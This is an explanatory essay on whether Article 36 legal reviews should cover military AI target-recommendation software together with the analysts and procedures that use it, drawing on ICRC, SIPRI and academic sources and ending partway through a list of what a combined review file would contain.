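# Legal review of military AI decision support as a combined human and machine system

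## Legal reviews, targeting decisions and AI decision support

In a legal review of a weapon, a state checks, before its armed forces start using the weapon, whether that use would break international law. The idea goes back at least to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of states gave up small exploding projectiles and agreed to return to the subject as science improved their armaments. Reviewers have mostly dealt with things that injure or destroy, such as bullets, mines, gases and missiles.

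Armed forces now also use AI decision support systems, which inform human decisions by describing a situation, predicting how it will develop or recommending what to do. The decision considered here is whether to attack a target. These programs do not fire weapons, and the effect of their output depends on the people who read it. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether states must review such software, and about whether a review should cover the program, its users, and their procedures and training as one human–machine system. Research institutes, the Red Cross, academic lawyers and defence ministries have each proposed partial answers.

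### Article 36 and the states it binds

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Both belong to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties fight armed conflicts. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state.

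The drafters left the key terms undefined. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) sets out the usual readings. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. "Means" once meant much the same as "weapons", but lawyers now tend to use it for non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method, such as high-altitude bombing, is a systematic way in which a force uses its weapons or means.

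In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja counts 174 states parties to the Protocol and 22 states that it does not bind, among them India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. The United States and Israel review weapons anyway. The United States set up a formal mechanism in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. According to Buchan, it conducts reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states even without a treaty. In 2016, Israel told a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons that Article 36 does not bind it, but that reviews are the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful means of warfare.

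The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, thinks the duty also binds states that have not joined the treaty. Its *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) derives a duty to review from states' general obligation to ensure respect for IHL. Buchan partly agrees, reading that obligation as requiring a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but only against IHL, whereas Article 36 requires review from the study stage, against every rule of international law that applies to the state.

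Few states are known to do any of this. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) named nine. In December 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) still knew of only "a very limited number" with a formal mechanism. Buchan's 2026 figure of fewer than 20 dates from July 2019 and comes from an article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict* (2019).

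Jevglevskaja, whose book cites work from as late as 2021, counts at least twenty states with review procedures. The count includes the ICRC's nine, four states whose reviewing authorities Jevglevskaja interviewed (Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland), and Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Italy, Mexico and Russia. It is generous, because these last seven mostly just stated in arms-control talks that they follow Article 36, though Denmark has since published its regulation. The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so the count covers eighteen of its 174 parties, or about one in ten. The true number could be higher because governments usually keep their reviews confidential, but a state may also have a procedure on paper and apply it badly.

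### How a traditional review runs

Article 36 prescribes no method, and the ICRC's 2006 Guide is the closest thing to a common template. The UK government (2016) expected the ICRC to update its guidance that year, and The Strategist reported in 2019 that an update was coming. But in September 2024 the ICRC said only that it had decided to start a project to update the Guide. No revised edition seems to have appeared since, and Buchan was still using the 2006 version in 2026.

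A reviewer first settles whether Article 36 covers the item. The ICRC reads the article broadly. In its reading, the article covers weapons of every type, lethal or not, and how troops are to use them under doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures. It also covers weapons bought off the shelf, and the buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review. Existing weapons are covered if a modification changes their function, or if their legality may have changed because the state has joined a new treaty. If it is unclear whether a device is a weapon, the ICRC advises asking the reviewing authority.

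Next, the reviewer checks for specific prohibitions, which are treaty or customary rules that ban or restrict a particular kind of weapon. The ICRC's list includes poison, biological and chemical weapons, bullets that expand in the body, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind. Nothing on the list is software, so a program that suggests targets would presumably pass this step quickly.

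If no specific prohibition applies, the reviewer turns to the general ones, which cover weapons of any kind. A state may not use a weapon of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It also may not use one that is indiscriminate by nature, either because nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or because nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The law also bans weapons that the user intends, or should expect, to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

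For cases that no existing rule covers, the ICRC's last test is whether the weapon accords with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a formula known as the Martens clause. Buchan thinks state practice does not support using the clause this way. He treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules, so a weapon could not fail a review on the clause alone.

At each step the reviewer considers the weapon in its normal or expected use. The ICRC does not ask states to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. This limit keeps the task manageable, but the reviewer has to know something about the users to judge what use to expect. The ICRC states that nobody can assess a weapon without considering how a force will use it, and that the same weapon may pass when used one way and fail when used another.

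The Guide calls for largely physical evidence. The reviewer needs a technical description of the weapon, the accuracy and failure rate of its targeting mechanism, and the area it covers. Doctors estimate the size of the wound and the likely death rate among victims, and environmental specialists estimate how long any damage would last. The ICRC wants the reviewing authority to have the power to order further tests if this evidence is not enough.

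If the reviewer finds that international law prohibits the weapon outright, the state should stop developing or buying it. If the weapon is lawful in its expected use, the reviewer can approve it without conditions. If some uses would be unlawful, the reviewer can make approval conditional. The reviewer then either limits operational use through the rules of engagement or standard operating procedures, or asks for changes to the weapon before approving it.

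Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects and fires at targets by itself. In tests, it might distinguish combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Instead of rejecting the vehicle, the reviewer can give commanders a checklist that reflects those results. The ICRC calls for a new review when new evidence about a weapon's performance or effects emerges, even after the weapon has been purchased.

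### The rules that apply to each attack

A lawful weapon can still serve an unlawful attack, and three principles of IHL govern that question:

- **Distinction:** those who attack must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter. An attack that nobody directs at a specific military objective is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.
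- **Proportionality:** an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack:** even where the expected harm is not excessive, commanders must do everything feasible to minimise harm to civilians and civilian objects.

The three principles depend heavily on circumstances. Buchan compares two soldiers who fire into dense woodland. One fires blindly because she hears rustling. The other is crossing enemy territory, has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that wood, and hears movement in it. Given what each soldier knew, the first attack is likely to be indiscriminate and the second is not. No reviewer could have settled either case in advance by examining the rifle, but a reviewer can ask whether a new weapon makes the three principles harder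 to follow, and attach conditions if it does.

Decision support systems supply information, so they bear directly on these judgements, but the law leaves the judgements to people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) holds that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks that they plan, decide upon or execute, even if machines carry out some of the technical tasks involved.

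### Where the software sits in the targeting cycle

Militaries organise these decisions in a process called the targeting cycle. Doctrines differ in the details, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a SIPRI report (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), condenses several of them into four phases: commanders set the overall goals; staff identify and list targets and choose the means of attacking them; forces carry out the mission; and staff assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back on one another. Force is used only in the third phase, but the decision to use it can begin in either of the first two.

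Software can support any of the phases by describing, predicting or recommending, and one system may do one or all of these. It describes when it filters intelligence and flags what seems relevant, predicts when it forecasts enemy troop movements, and recommends when it nominates a target or proposes a course of action. None of this strictly needs modern AI, since older "expert systems" did similar work with hand-written rules. Current concern centres on machine learning, including large language models, which can combine many sources of data at once.

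Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that meaningful AI support for the first phase was probably still more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may shape goals indirectly. The most contested uses fall in the second phase. A system can compare data on people's daily movements and habits with data on suspected fighters, and suggest those who match as potential targets. One American company has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a given target. Other tools could help protect civilians at this stage, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure so that planners can better estimate the damage an attack would do.

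During the mission, software can track a target or show which weapons are available and suitable. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given place. After the mission, software can help assess the damage.

Several people may make decisions between an AI system's output and an attack. Drawing on press reports, Buchan describes Israel's use of Lavender, a system that combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. Human analysts check whether each person is a lawful target and pass their recommendations to more senior intelligence officers, who make the final choice. The names then go to the people who plan and carry out attacks, who decide when, where and how to strike.

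This chain separates decision support from an autonomous weapon, which selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A system's settings can determine which of the two it is. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the decision to engage to the operator in manual mode but engages the selected target by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

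The traditional review was built for items whose effects a tester can measure. Testers record a rifle's accuracy and failure rate at a range, and wound specialists study what its bullets do. The ICRC has always treated a weapon's effects as the joint result of its design and the manner of its use, but a bullet makes much the same wound whoever pulls the trigger. A recommendation from decision support software has no physical effect to measure. Blanchard and Bruun note that a false identification by such software causes harm only if a person both accepts it as true and acts on it.

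Suppose a program nominates a hundred people as targets and is wrong about ten. If the analysts who check the list catch nine of the errors, one wrong name goes forward to the planners. If the analysts are short of time, or inclined to trust the machine over their own judgement (automation bias), they may catch only one, and nine wrong names go forward. The program's error rate is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who tested only the program would not know which outcome to expect.

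## The case for reviewing the weapon and leaving decision support to commanders

One answer is that reviewers should leave this problem alone. If the number of wrong names that reach the planners depends on the analysts, the law should regulate the analysts and their commanders, and the law of attack already does. On this narrow view, a state reviews its rifles, bombs and missiles, but not its decision support software, which belongs to the staff work that comes before an attack, like an intelligence report or a map.

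The case for reviewing only the weapon is serious, although no government seems to have argued it in full for AI. The closest practice is the American policy of reviewing only "weapons or weapon systems". The rest of the case comes from older definitions and from points that supporters of wider review concede.

The first argument for reviewing only the weapon is that most of the rules a reviewer applies concern injury and destruction, and a list of names produced by software causes neither. Blanchard and Bruun, who do not argue for this narrow view, observe that decision support informs legal assessments but does not carry them out, and that in principle it works under human supervision. The law of attack binds a person who acts on a wrong name in the same way whether a program, an informer or a colleague supplied it.

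A reviewer also works too early to settle such questions. McClelland, then the army lawyer who reviewed all land equipment for the British armed forces, argued in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003) that rules of engagement belong to a particular operation, so nobody can anticipate them in a legal review. Reviewers cannot anticipate the facts behind a strike either, such as who else will be in the house. Legal approval might even do harm if officers took it as a reason to check the program's output less.

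The wording of Article 36 also gives the narrow view some support. Klonowska (2022), who wants much wider reviews, explains that lawyers used to read "means" and "methods" together, as a weapon's design and the way a force expects to use it. The ICRC has explained the terms to states the same way. If the terms mean only this, the article covers only weapons.

Extending legal review to decision support would also add to reviewers' workload. McClelland writes that military procurement runs "from beds to sophisticated weaponry", and much of that equipment contributes in some way to decisions to attack. A duty to review every map, sensor and database would have no obvious end. McClelland warned that a single reviewer with many items causes delay, and that a committee of senior people may be slow because it seldom meets. According to SIPRI, reviews of weapons with automated features already take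 significant technical and financial resources. Few states are known to conduct any reviews, and adding software could take time away from reviewing munitions.

### Where a weapon system ends

Anyone who reviews only weapons still has to decide what counts as part of the weapon, since a missile is of little use without the equipment that guides it. Buchan cites a 1979 US Army regulation that defined a weapon system narrowly, as the weapon plus the components it needs to operate, but only those "having a direct injuring or damaging effect on individuals or property". That included projectiles, mines and explosives, but presumably not a radar or a targeting computer. Current American practice may be broader.

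Buchan thinks the boundary of the weapon system makes little practical difference for most states, because equipment outside it will probably need review as a means of warfare anyway. The boundary matters for the United States, which does not review means and methods of warfare more generally, so software that is not part of an American weapon system gets no legal review of this kind.

The Netherlands and Switzerland offered a looser test in *Weapons Review Mechanisms*, a 2017 working paper for the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The test is whether an item forms an "integral element" of the weapon. In their example, if a state buys and installs a targeting sensor as part of a missile system, or perhaps as a critical component of it, the reviewer of the missile has to consider the sensor. Buchan takes the test to cover radars, sensors and software that are critical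 to enabling an attack.

The 1979 wording left out sensors because they do not injure anyone. The Dutch and Swiss test includes some of them, but not every sensor an army owns. A sensor that meets the test would presumably not count if it were mounted on a watchtower instead.

Buchan applies the idea to Israel's Iron Dome, an air defence system that identifies incoming projectiles, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, works out when it is safe to intercept them given the falling debris, and fires. Buchan regards it as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying the target to engaging it, so it would not make sense to review the software and the interceptor separately.

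A state that reviews only weapon systems could adopt this test and still leave out most decision support. But the two governments did not offer the test as a full account of Article 36. They also wrote, in a passage Klonowska quotes, that what should count as a means apart from weapons "is up for debate". Their paper is good authority for including a missile's sensor in the review, but not for excluding a program used in a headquarters.

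### Software as a means of warfare

The main reply to the narrow view is that "means" covers more than weapons. This reply rests largely on a definition in McClelland's 2003 article, which covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a "direct impact on the offensive capability of the force to which they belong". McClelland was defining "means" and "methods" together, but later writers, including Buchan, apply the definition to "means" alone. The article gave McClelland's personal opinion, not the British government's.

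McClelland's example is a mine clearance vehicle. It injures nobody and may raise no legal difficulty, but it lets a force advance where it otherwise could not. In this definition, "direct" describes the effect on what the force can do, not on a victim. So decision support does not fall outside the definition just because it never hurts anyone by itself.

McClelland's harder example was communications systems, which are much closer to present-day AI. By 2003 they were already collating and analysing information as well as carrying it. McClelland proposed that a system falls within Article 36 if it analyses target data and provides a target solution or profile, because it is then an integral part of the targeting decision. A system falls outside if it only passes the data on, or if it only displays the location of military formations without altering the nature or content of the data.

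Both tests use the word "integral", and much of the dispute is about what the item must be integral to. The Netherlands and Switzerland require it to be integral to the weapon, while McClelland considers it enough that the item is integral to the decision.

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Article 36 Reviews*, a SIPRI report on emerging technologies, would extend review further, to a surveillance system that "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". The UK government's 2016 list was broader still and included laser designators, software for processing target data, and data links. McClelland would have excluded a link that only moves data.

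Other governments define their terms differently. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collects their answers. Germany counts objects that directly influence offensive or defensive capabilities, Belgium includes means in its definition of weapons, and the Netherlands reviews instruments intended to cause harm or damage.

Buchan uses McClelland's definition and the SIPRI sentence to classify actual systems. Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Gospel (an Israeli program that suggests buildings and other structures as targets) are means of warfare because they help people identify enemy forces or structures, and so directly affect Israel's capacity to attack. This holds even though people make the final decision. Programs that map terrain or help military aircraft and ships navigate are not means of warfare.

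The exclusion of maps does not obviously follow from the SIPRI sentence. Planners look at maps when they choose targets, so a mapping program may well process information used in targeting. McClelland's distinction between altering data and displaying it explains the exclusion better.

Klonowska offers a more elaborate filter, with four questions about any item that might need review:

- Could the item, or its expected use, break international law?
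- Will it form an integral part of critical decisions, such as those about targets?
- Does it interpret, translate or filter information before people see it, or does it only display it?
- Does the force intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities?

A plain video feed would be excluded from review because it interprets nothing. Software that matches faces from a drone's camera against a database of suspects and recommends targets from the matches would probably qualify on all four questions. The question about legality is somewhat circular, since a review exists to answer it. But the other three would exclude most of an army's equipment, which is a fair answer to the complaint about maps and databases. That complaint justifies limiting what gets reviewed, but not limiting it to the weapon. It still has some force for the remaining software, which may be expensive to test.

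Klonowska also points to cyber operations. Rule 110 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of how international law applies to them, calls for legal reviews of cyber means of warfare, even though malicious code may do its damage only through a chain of effects. The requirement does not cover passive espionage. The comparison is useful but limited, because malicious code, once released, may cause damage through machines alone, whereas a target recommendation leads to an explosion through people who are supposed to be able to stop it. The narrow view depends on their doing so.

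In an April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, the ICRC called for legal reviews of two groups of decision support systems, according to Blanchard and Bruun. It classes systems integrated into weapon platforms as means of warfare, and systems that influence how a force uses its weapons as methods of warfare.

The ICRC's position fits the older reading of "means" and "methods" surprisingly well. Software built into a platform is part of the weapon's design, and software that shapes the choice of targets is part of how the force uses the weapon. The ICRC can therefore support broad review without McClelland's definition, and the older reading supports the narrow view less than it first appears to. Buchan treats Lavender as a means, but under the ICRC's scheme it would more naturally be a method, unless someone connected it to a weapon.

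### A map, a target list and an automatic cue

Suppose an army buys a program that shows the positions of friendly and enemy units on a digital map. Few people would require a legal review, because the program is not part of a weapon and does not change the content of the data, and Buchan expressly excludes terrain mapping. Only the SIPRI sentence, read literally, might cover it. The answer changes if the army loads the map into a missile that steers by comparing it with the ground below, because the map is then an integral element of the missile.

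Now suppose that the program also labels buildings, rather than only displaying data, and that it marks a school as a warehouse. Blanchard and Bruun point out that wrong information about the presence of civilians can lead planners to misjudge the expected harm from an attack. Klonowska's questions would cover such a program. McClelland's definition fits less easily, because knowing where the schools are does not obviously add to a force's offensive capability. One could reply that a good damage estimate lets a force attack targets it would otherwise have to leave alone. Even so, it is awkward that a test based on offensive capability might miss software whose errors are dangerous to civilians.

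The two sides disagree most sharply about target-nomination tools. Such a tool runs in a headquarters and nominates people or buildings as targets. An aircraft may strike one target, artillery may shell another, and a third may never be attacked. The tool is not integral to any particular weapon, so it falls outside both the 1979 American wording and the Dutch and Swiss test. McClelland's reference to a target solution or profile describes it almost exactly. Buchan counts such tools as means of warfare, the British list covers software for processing target data, and the ICRC would probably call the tools methods of warfare.

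The narrow view's best point here is that the law already binds whoever approves the attack. But the same law binds the soldier who fires a rifle, and states still review rifles. A defender of the narrow view could answer that a rifle has a fixed capacity to wound, which a reviewer can usefully examine, while a name on a list has no such capacity. That difference is real, but a nomination tool also has a fixed property, namely how often it is wrong and about whom.

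A commander is badly placed to discover this. The officer who receives a name can ask for a second source or fresh surveillance, but cannot test the program on several thousand cases with known answers in the middle of a war, so someone has to do that beforehand. A state could treat this as ordinary product testing and leave it to engineers, with no lawyer involved. But the engineers would need to know which errors matter legally, and a buyer who mainly wants more targets, faster, may not ask them to find out. In this case the reply seems stronger than the narrow view, at least as policy. It is less secure as a reading of the treaty, because it depends on a definition of "means" that not all states share.

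The disagreement nearly disappears when a tool cues a weapon automatically. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that connect decision support to real-time fire control, so the software can cue a weapons platform on the user's behalf. Their sources include announcements about air defence and about drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft. Such software is an integral element of the weapon, and the ICRC counts it as a means because it is part of the platform. If a person still has to approve each shot, the chain is not unbroken in the way Buchan describes for Iron Dome, but the missile's sensor did not need an unbroken chain either. Only the 1979 wording leaves room for doubt, because the cueing software does no damage itself.

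The difficulty for the narrow view is that the nomination tool and the cueing tool may be the same program. An army could use it for a year to suggest targets, with no legal review, and then connect it to a gun. The program would make the same mistakes before and after the connection. The connection still matters because, as Blanchard and Bruun note, it removes friction between the software's output and the harm, which leaves people less chance to catch a mistake. But friction can also disappear without a connection, and they warn that an operator who passively approves recommendations may effectively turn decision support into an autonomous weapon. A rule that requires review only when there is a physical or digital link to a weapon would not cover that case.

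States have not jointly settled any of this. In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found it unclear how far Article 36 covers decision support, especially components such as critical software, and wrote that states and experts had yet to address the question systematically. Some experts had addressed it individually, and Buchan has since added a detailed classification. But their answers start from different definitions, and the national definitions in the SIPRI compendium do not specifically cover target recommendations. Governments also had no multilateral forum dedicated to these systems where they could compare views.

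### A review of the software alone

Even if a state accepts Buchan's classification and reviews its nomination tool as a means of warfare, the reviewer might never examine the analysts. McClelland, whose definition brings the tool within Article 36, excludes the armed forces' tactics, techniques and procedures from the review. McClelland also excludes rules of engagement, although the reviewer may comment on future ones if the equipment makes this necessary.

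McClelland's reviewer studies the equipment in the context of its expected use. The evidence includes the "concept of use", which is the declared plan for fitting the equipment into operations, and operational analysis, in which the military models the equipment on a computer in a range of scenarios and compares it with whatever it will replace. These documents may describe safeguards, such as a second analyst who checks every name. But they describe the users as planners imagine them, and a reviewer could read all of them without learning whether the second analyst has an hour or a minute for each name.

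A reviewer could therefore record the tool's error rate, note that the concept of use requires human checking, and approve the tool as a lawful means without considering how many of the errors analysts would catch.

The ICRC's rule against assessing equipment apart from its use would not clearly prevent this shortcut, since a reviewer could claim to have met the rule by reading the manual. The shortcut is harder to defend if the tool counts as a method of warfare, because the review then covers how the force chooses and attacks its targets. Buchan notes that Klonowska ultimately relies on that classification.

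## The case for reviewing the people and the software together

Calling decision support a method of warfare is attractive because a reviewer would then have to examine how a force chooses its targets, including the part people play as well as the software. Klonowska argues for reviewing decision support in *Article 36* (2022), a chapter in volume 23 of the Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law. The chapter is probably the closest thing to a legal foundation for reviewing a program and its users as one human–machine system.

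### Decision support as a method of warfare

Klonowska starts from the premise that software, operators and commanders bring about attacks together, and that the same outcome would not occur without the software. The chapter calls this "co-production of hostilities". Buchan reads Klonowska as implying that decision support could be a means of warfare, but concluding that Article 36 applies as long as it is at least a method. On this reading, the duty to review does not depend on whether a list of names is a kind of equipment, a question that makes definitions of "means" hard to apply.

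It is less clear how much of a headquarters' routine counts as a "method". Buchan limits the word to systematic, or "structural", use and, like McClelland, excludes the tactics, techniques and procedures of troops on the battlefield. If every checking procedure counted as a tactic, the combined review would lose most of its content. A sensible reading is that a standing rule, such as one requiring two analysts to check every name, is structural use, while one analyst's handling of one name is not. But Buchan's own AI example of a method is attacking with swarms of drones, which gives little guidance on headquarters procedures.

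Klonowska's chapter sets four criteria for deciding whether an item needs review, based on how states understand weapons, means and methods. The item must pose a challenge to applying IHL, be integral to military decision-making, significantly affect operations, and contribute to critical offensive capabilities. A state should not deploy an item that meets all four without carefully examining whether it is legal.

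These differ a little from the four questions in Klonowska's shorter account of the same year. Asking whether an item makes the law harder to apply is less circular than asking whether it could break the law. But the mapping program that marks a school as a warehouse might not meet the requirement about offensive capabilities, and so might not be reviewed.

The criteria decide which systems a state reviews, and they also suggest what the reviewer should examine. Klonowska imagines face-recognition software that misidentifies some women, so a small percentage of its targets are wrong. A force might run it alongside operations while it learns and improves, but making it an integral part of targeting would be highly problematic, because its recommendations could lead to unlawful decisions. The bias may be identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to find out what role the software plays among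 the people who use it. That role may differ from the one described in the manual. Klonowska adds that software can become integral even when it does not act autonomously, because users lose their own skills or defer to the machine.

Klonowska went further in a 2023 panel discussion at a summit on military AI in The Hague, summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). Klonowska criticised the popular phrase "meaningful human control" for implying that a person judges the situation independently, when in practice nobody can separate the machine's influence from the person's. The phrase also reduces the question to whether control exists. Much depends on details that a reviewer will not find in the code, such as whether the user has one, three or five hours to decide.

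### The same program with careful and hurried checkers

An invented example shows how much the checkers can matter. Suppose a program nominates 1,000 people as targets, and 100 of the nominations are wrong. Careful checkers reject 80 of the wrong nominations and 5% of the 900 right ones. Hurried checkers reject only 20 of the wrong nominations and 2% of the right ones.

| | Program's output | Approved by careful checkers | Approved by hurried checkers |
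| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right names | 900 | 855 | 882 |
| Wrong names | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All names | 1,000 | 875 | 962 |
| Share that is wrong | 10% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

The software is the same in both cases, but the hurried checkers approve four times as many wrong names. In general, let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong names that the checkers reject, and *r* the share of right names that they reject. The share of approved names that are wrong is then:

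*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

A technical test of the program measures only *e*. To bring the hurried checkers' result down to 2.3% by improving the software alone, engineers would have to cut the wrong nominations from 100 to about 28.

The formula also shows how a better program can produce a worse result. Suppose an upgrade halves the wrong nominations to 50, and the careful checkers are so impressed that they start to behave like the hurried ones. They then approve 971 names, 40 of them wrong. The share of wrong approvals rises from 2.3% to 4.1%, but a reviewer who tested only the software would record a large improvement.

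Careful checking loses 27 correct names that hurried checkers would have kept. A commander may well notice those missing targets sooner than the 60 wrong names that the careful checkers stopped. Neither result is a pass or a fail. At the 2023 panel, Klonowska listed the sufficient level of accuracy among the open questions, and asked whether the comparison should be with a person with a gun or with something else.

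The number of nominations in the example is plausible. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the United States credits AI decision support with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Twenty checkers working ten hours each would have 12 minutes per target, or six minutes per check if two people had to check every target. Whether a rule requiring a second check is meaningful therefore depends on staffing.

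Buchan suggests that a reviewer might require direct human control at all times if technical experts cannot show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. Both sets of checkers in the example would meet that condition, because a person approves every name, so it is less reassuring than it might seem. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Villar, 2026) makes a similar point about the AI company Anthropic, which in February 2026 declined to let the US Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons. In Villar's view, that limit seems to treat the presence of a person who authorises the attack as the central safeguard, and this may not be enough.

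The US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate human error from software error. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the strike killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. The New York Times reported that internal American investigations traced the strike to outdated data that had led to the school being identified as a military base. The internal report attributed this to human error and not to the technology.

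An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, replies that it may be a mistake to separate human error from the AI systems used in targeting, because those systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions. That is plausible, but it does not prove that AI contributed to the Minab strike, and the Department of Defense had made no official statement by mid-July. The causes are clearer in the invented example, where each of the 80 wrong approvals began as the program's mistake and went through because a checker missed it. An investigator could blame either the program or the checker, but a reviewer trying to reduce wrong approvals would have to examine both.

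### SIPRI's three factors as questions for a reviewer

Blanchard and Bruun describe a system's surroundings in more detail, using three sets of contextual factors: operating conditions, system affordances and control architectures. They present these as factors in the risk of unintended harm from both autonomous weapons and decision support, and suggest that future policy could focus on them. They do not present them as tests for a legal review, so turning them into questions for a reviewer goes slightly beyond what they propose.

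Operating conditions are the properties of the environment in which a force uses the system, including whether the force knows the environment in advance and can observe it, how cluttered it is, and how quickly it changes. The risk to civilians is lower where few are present. A reviewer could ask which environments the testers covered and how they differ from those where the force expects to use the system. For decision support, the reviewer should probably ask about the headquarters as well as the battlefield, including how many nominations arrive in a shift. Blanchard and Bruun treat speed as a separate source of risk, because a faster process allows attacks before anyone has obtained better information about the target or discovered that civilians are there.

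System affordances are the actions that the software, the hardware and their connections make possible. Reviewers can ask whether anyone can connect the program to a weapon, and what users can do with an output they distrust. Blanchard and Bruun argue that efforts to reduce the risk from decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard inaccurate outputs.

The layout of a screen can affect this. At the 2023 panel, Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch research organisation TNO, contrasted a system that shows the user only the highest-scoring action with one that sets out the pros and cons of several. The second makes it easier to be critical, but an explanation that is too long leaves the user no time to consider it. The screen's designers can therefore raise or lower *c* without changing the model that produces the names.

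Control architectures are the organisational and technical arrangements that determine who can authorise the use of a system, under what conditions and with how much automation. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of Gospel, where a person formally authorises each strike. The process reportedly moves from recommendation to attack so quickly and easily that this authorisation could become a formality. A reviewer would therefore ask who may approve a target, what that person must check first, and whether they can still make those checks at the planned pace.

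They also suggest that forces verify outputs at relevant stages of the targeting cycle, and make someone responsible for weighing the outputs and communicating them properly in wider intelligence assessments. Without careful communication, an output can seem more certain as it is passed on. A program may produce a tentative match, an analyst may summarise it as a probable one, and the planners may then read it as an established fact. This can happen even when everyone follows the procedure, so a reviewer would need to trace a few outputs from one office to the next.

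### Legal review as one layer among several

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) proposes a broader framework. Assaad, a lecturer in engineering, and Dorsey, a professor of international law, call it "layered" because it spreads legal safeguards over the system's lifecycle, the targeting cycle and the legal review.

Assaad and Dorsey divide the lifecycle into four stages, condensed from a nine-stage model by a research group at the engineering association IEEE. Planners identify the legal obligations early. Designers make the system explainable and auditable, so that others can later trace what it did. Developers establish suitable tests. Once the force deploys the system, its operators receive training in the technology and their legal accountability. Within the targeting cycle, people keep the authority to question or override recommendations, from the development of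 a target to the assessment after a strike. The legal review then checks for compliance, and Assaad and Dorsey think it may have to be repeated as the software changes.

They also concede that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. In their view, the problem in Gaza lies more in how Israel used these systems, at a speed and scale that complicate compliance with IHL, than in the systems' design or initial assessment.

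People who want to review only weapons could use this to argue that if the systems might pass review and the harm came from their use, perhaps the law of attack is the right remedy. Supporters of a combined review would answer that a review leaves out too much if it can pass such systems without considering how a force will use them. Assaad and Dorsey lean towards the second view, but they say it is unresolved how to make legal reviews robust enough to address the manner and context of use.

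Their framework does not guarantee a combined review. An army could follow it by having engineers test the software, a training branch prepare the users and a lawyer review the program. In the invented example, the engineers would then know the program's error rate, and the training branch might know how many errors the checkers catch, but nobody would have to put the two figures together. A combined review makes one office responsible for doing so.

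Assaad and Dorsey note that system architectures rarely include safeguards for proportionality assessments or for estimates of harm to civilians, and that building them in is arguably not technically possible. If so, those safeguards have to lie mainly with the people and their procedures, and a reviewer who examines only the software will miss them.

Dorsey had already made the underlying argument with Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025). They use the reported Israeli practice since October 2023 to challenge the assumption that decision support is benign because it merely helps people. They argue that its growing role in identifying, selecting and nominating targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, and that bias, system error and speed can distort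 oversight.

The article's legal focus is the duty to take precautions in attack, and it urges regulators, militaries and technologists to look beyond autonomous weapons. It therefore supports the premise of a combined review more than any particular design for one. Its case study relies on reports about Israeli practice, so it is better evidence of how oversight can fail than of how often it fails.

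### What a combined review file would contain

No single body seems to have set out a complete file for such a review. It would have to combine items from different proposals, and their authors made several of them for other purposes. The item on errors, for instance, borrows from Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, which concerns the duty to verify targets before an attack. A reasonable file would contain:

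- A statement of which decisions the system informs and how integral it is to them. Klonowska's criteria require this, though their purpose is to decide whether the state must review the system at all.
- A technical description, with an account of how developers trained and tested the program. The ICRC's 2006 Guide asks for a technical description of any weapon, and Buchan wants reviewers to understand the training and the test results.
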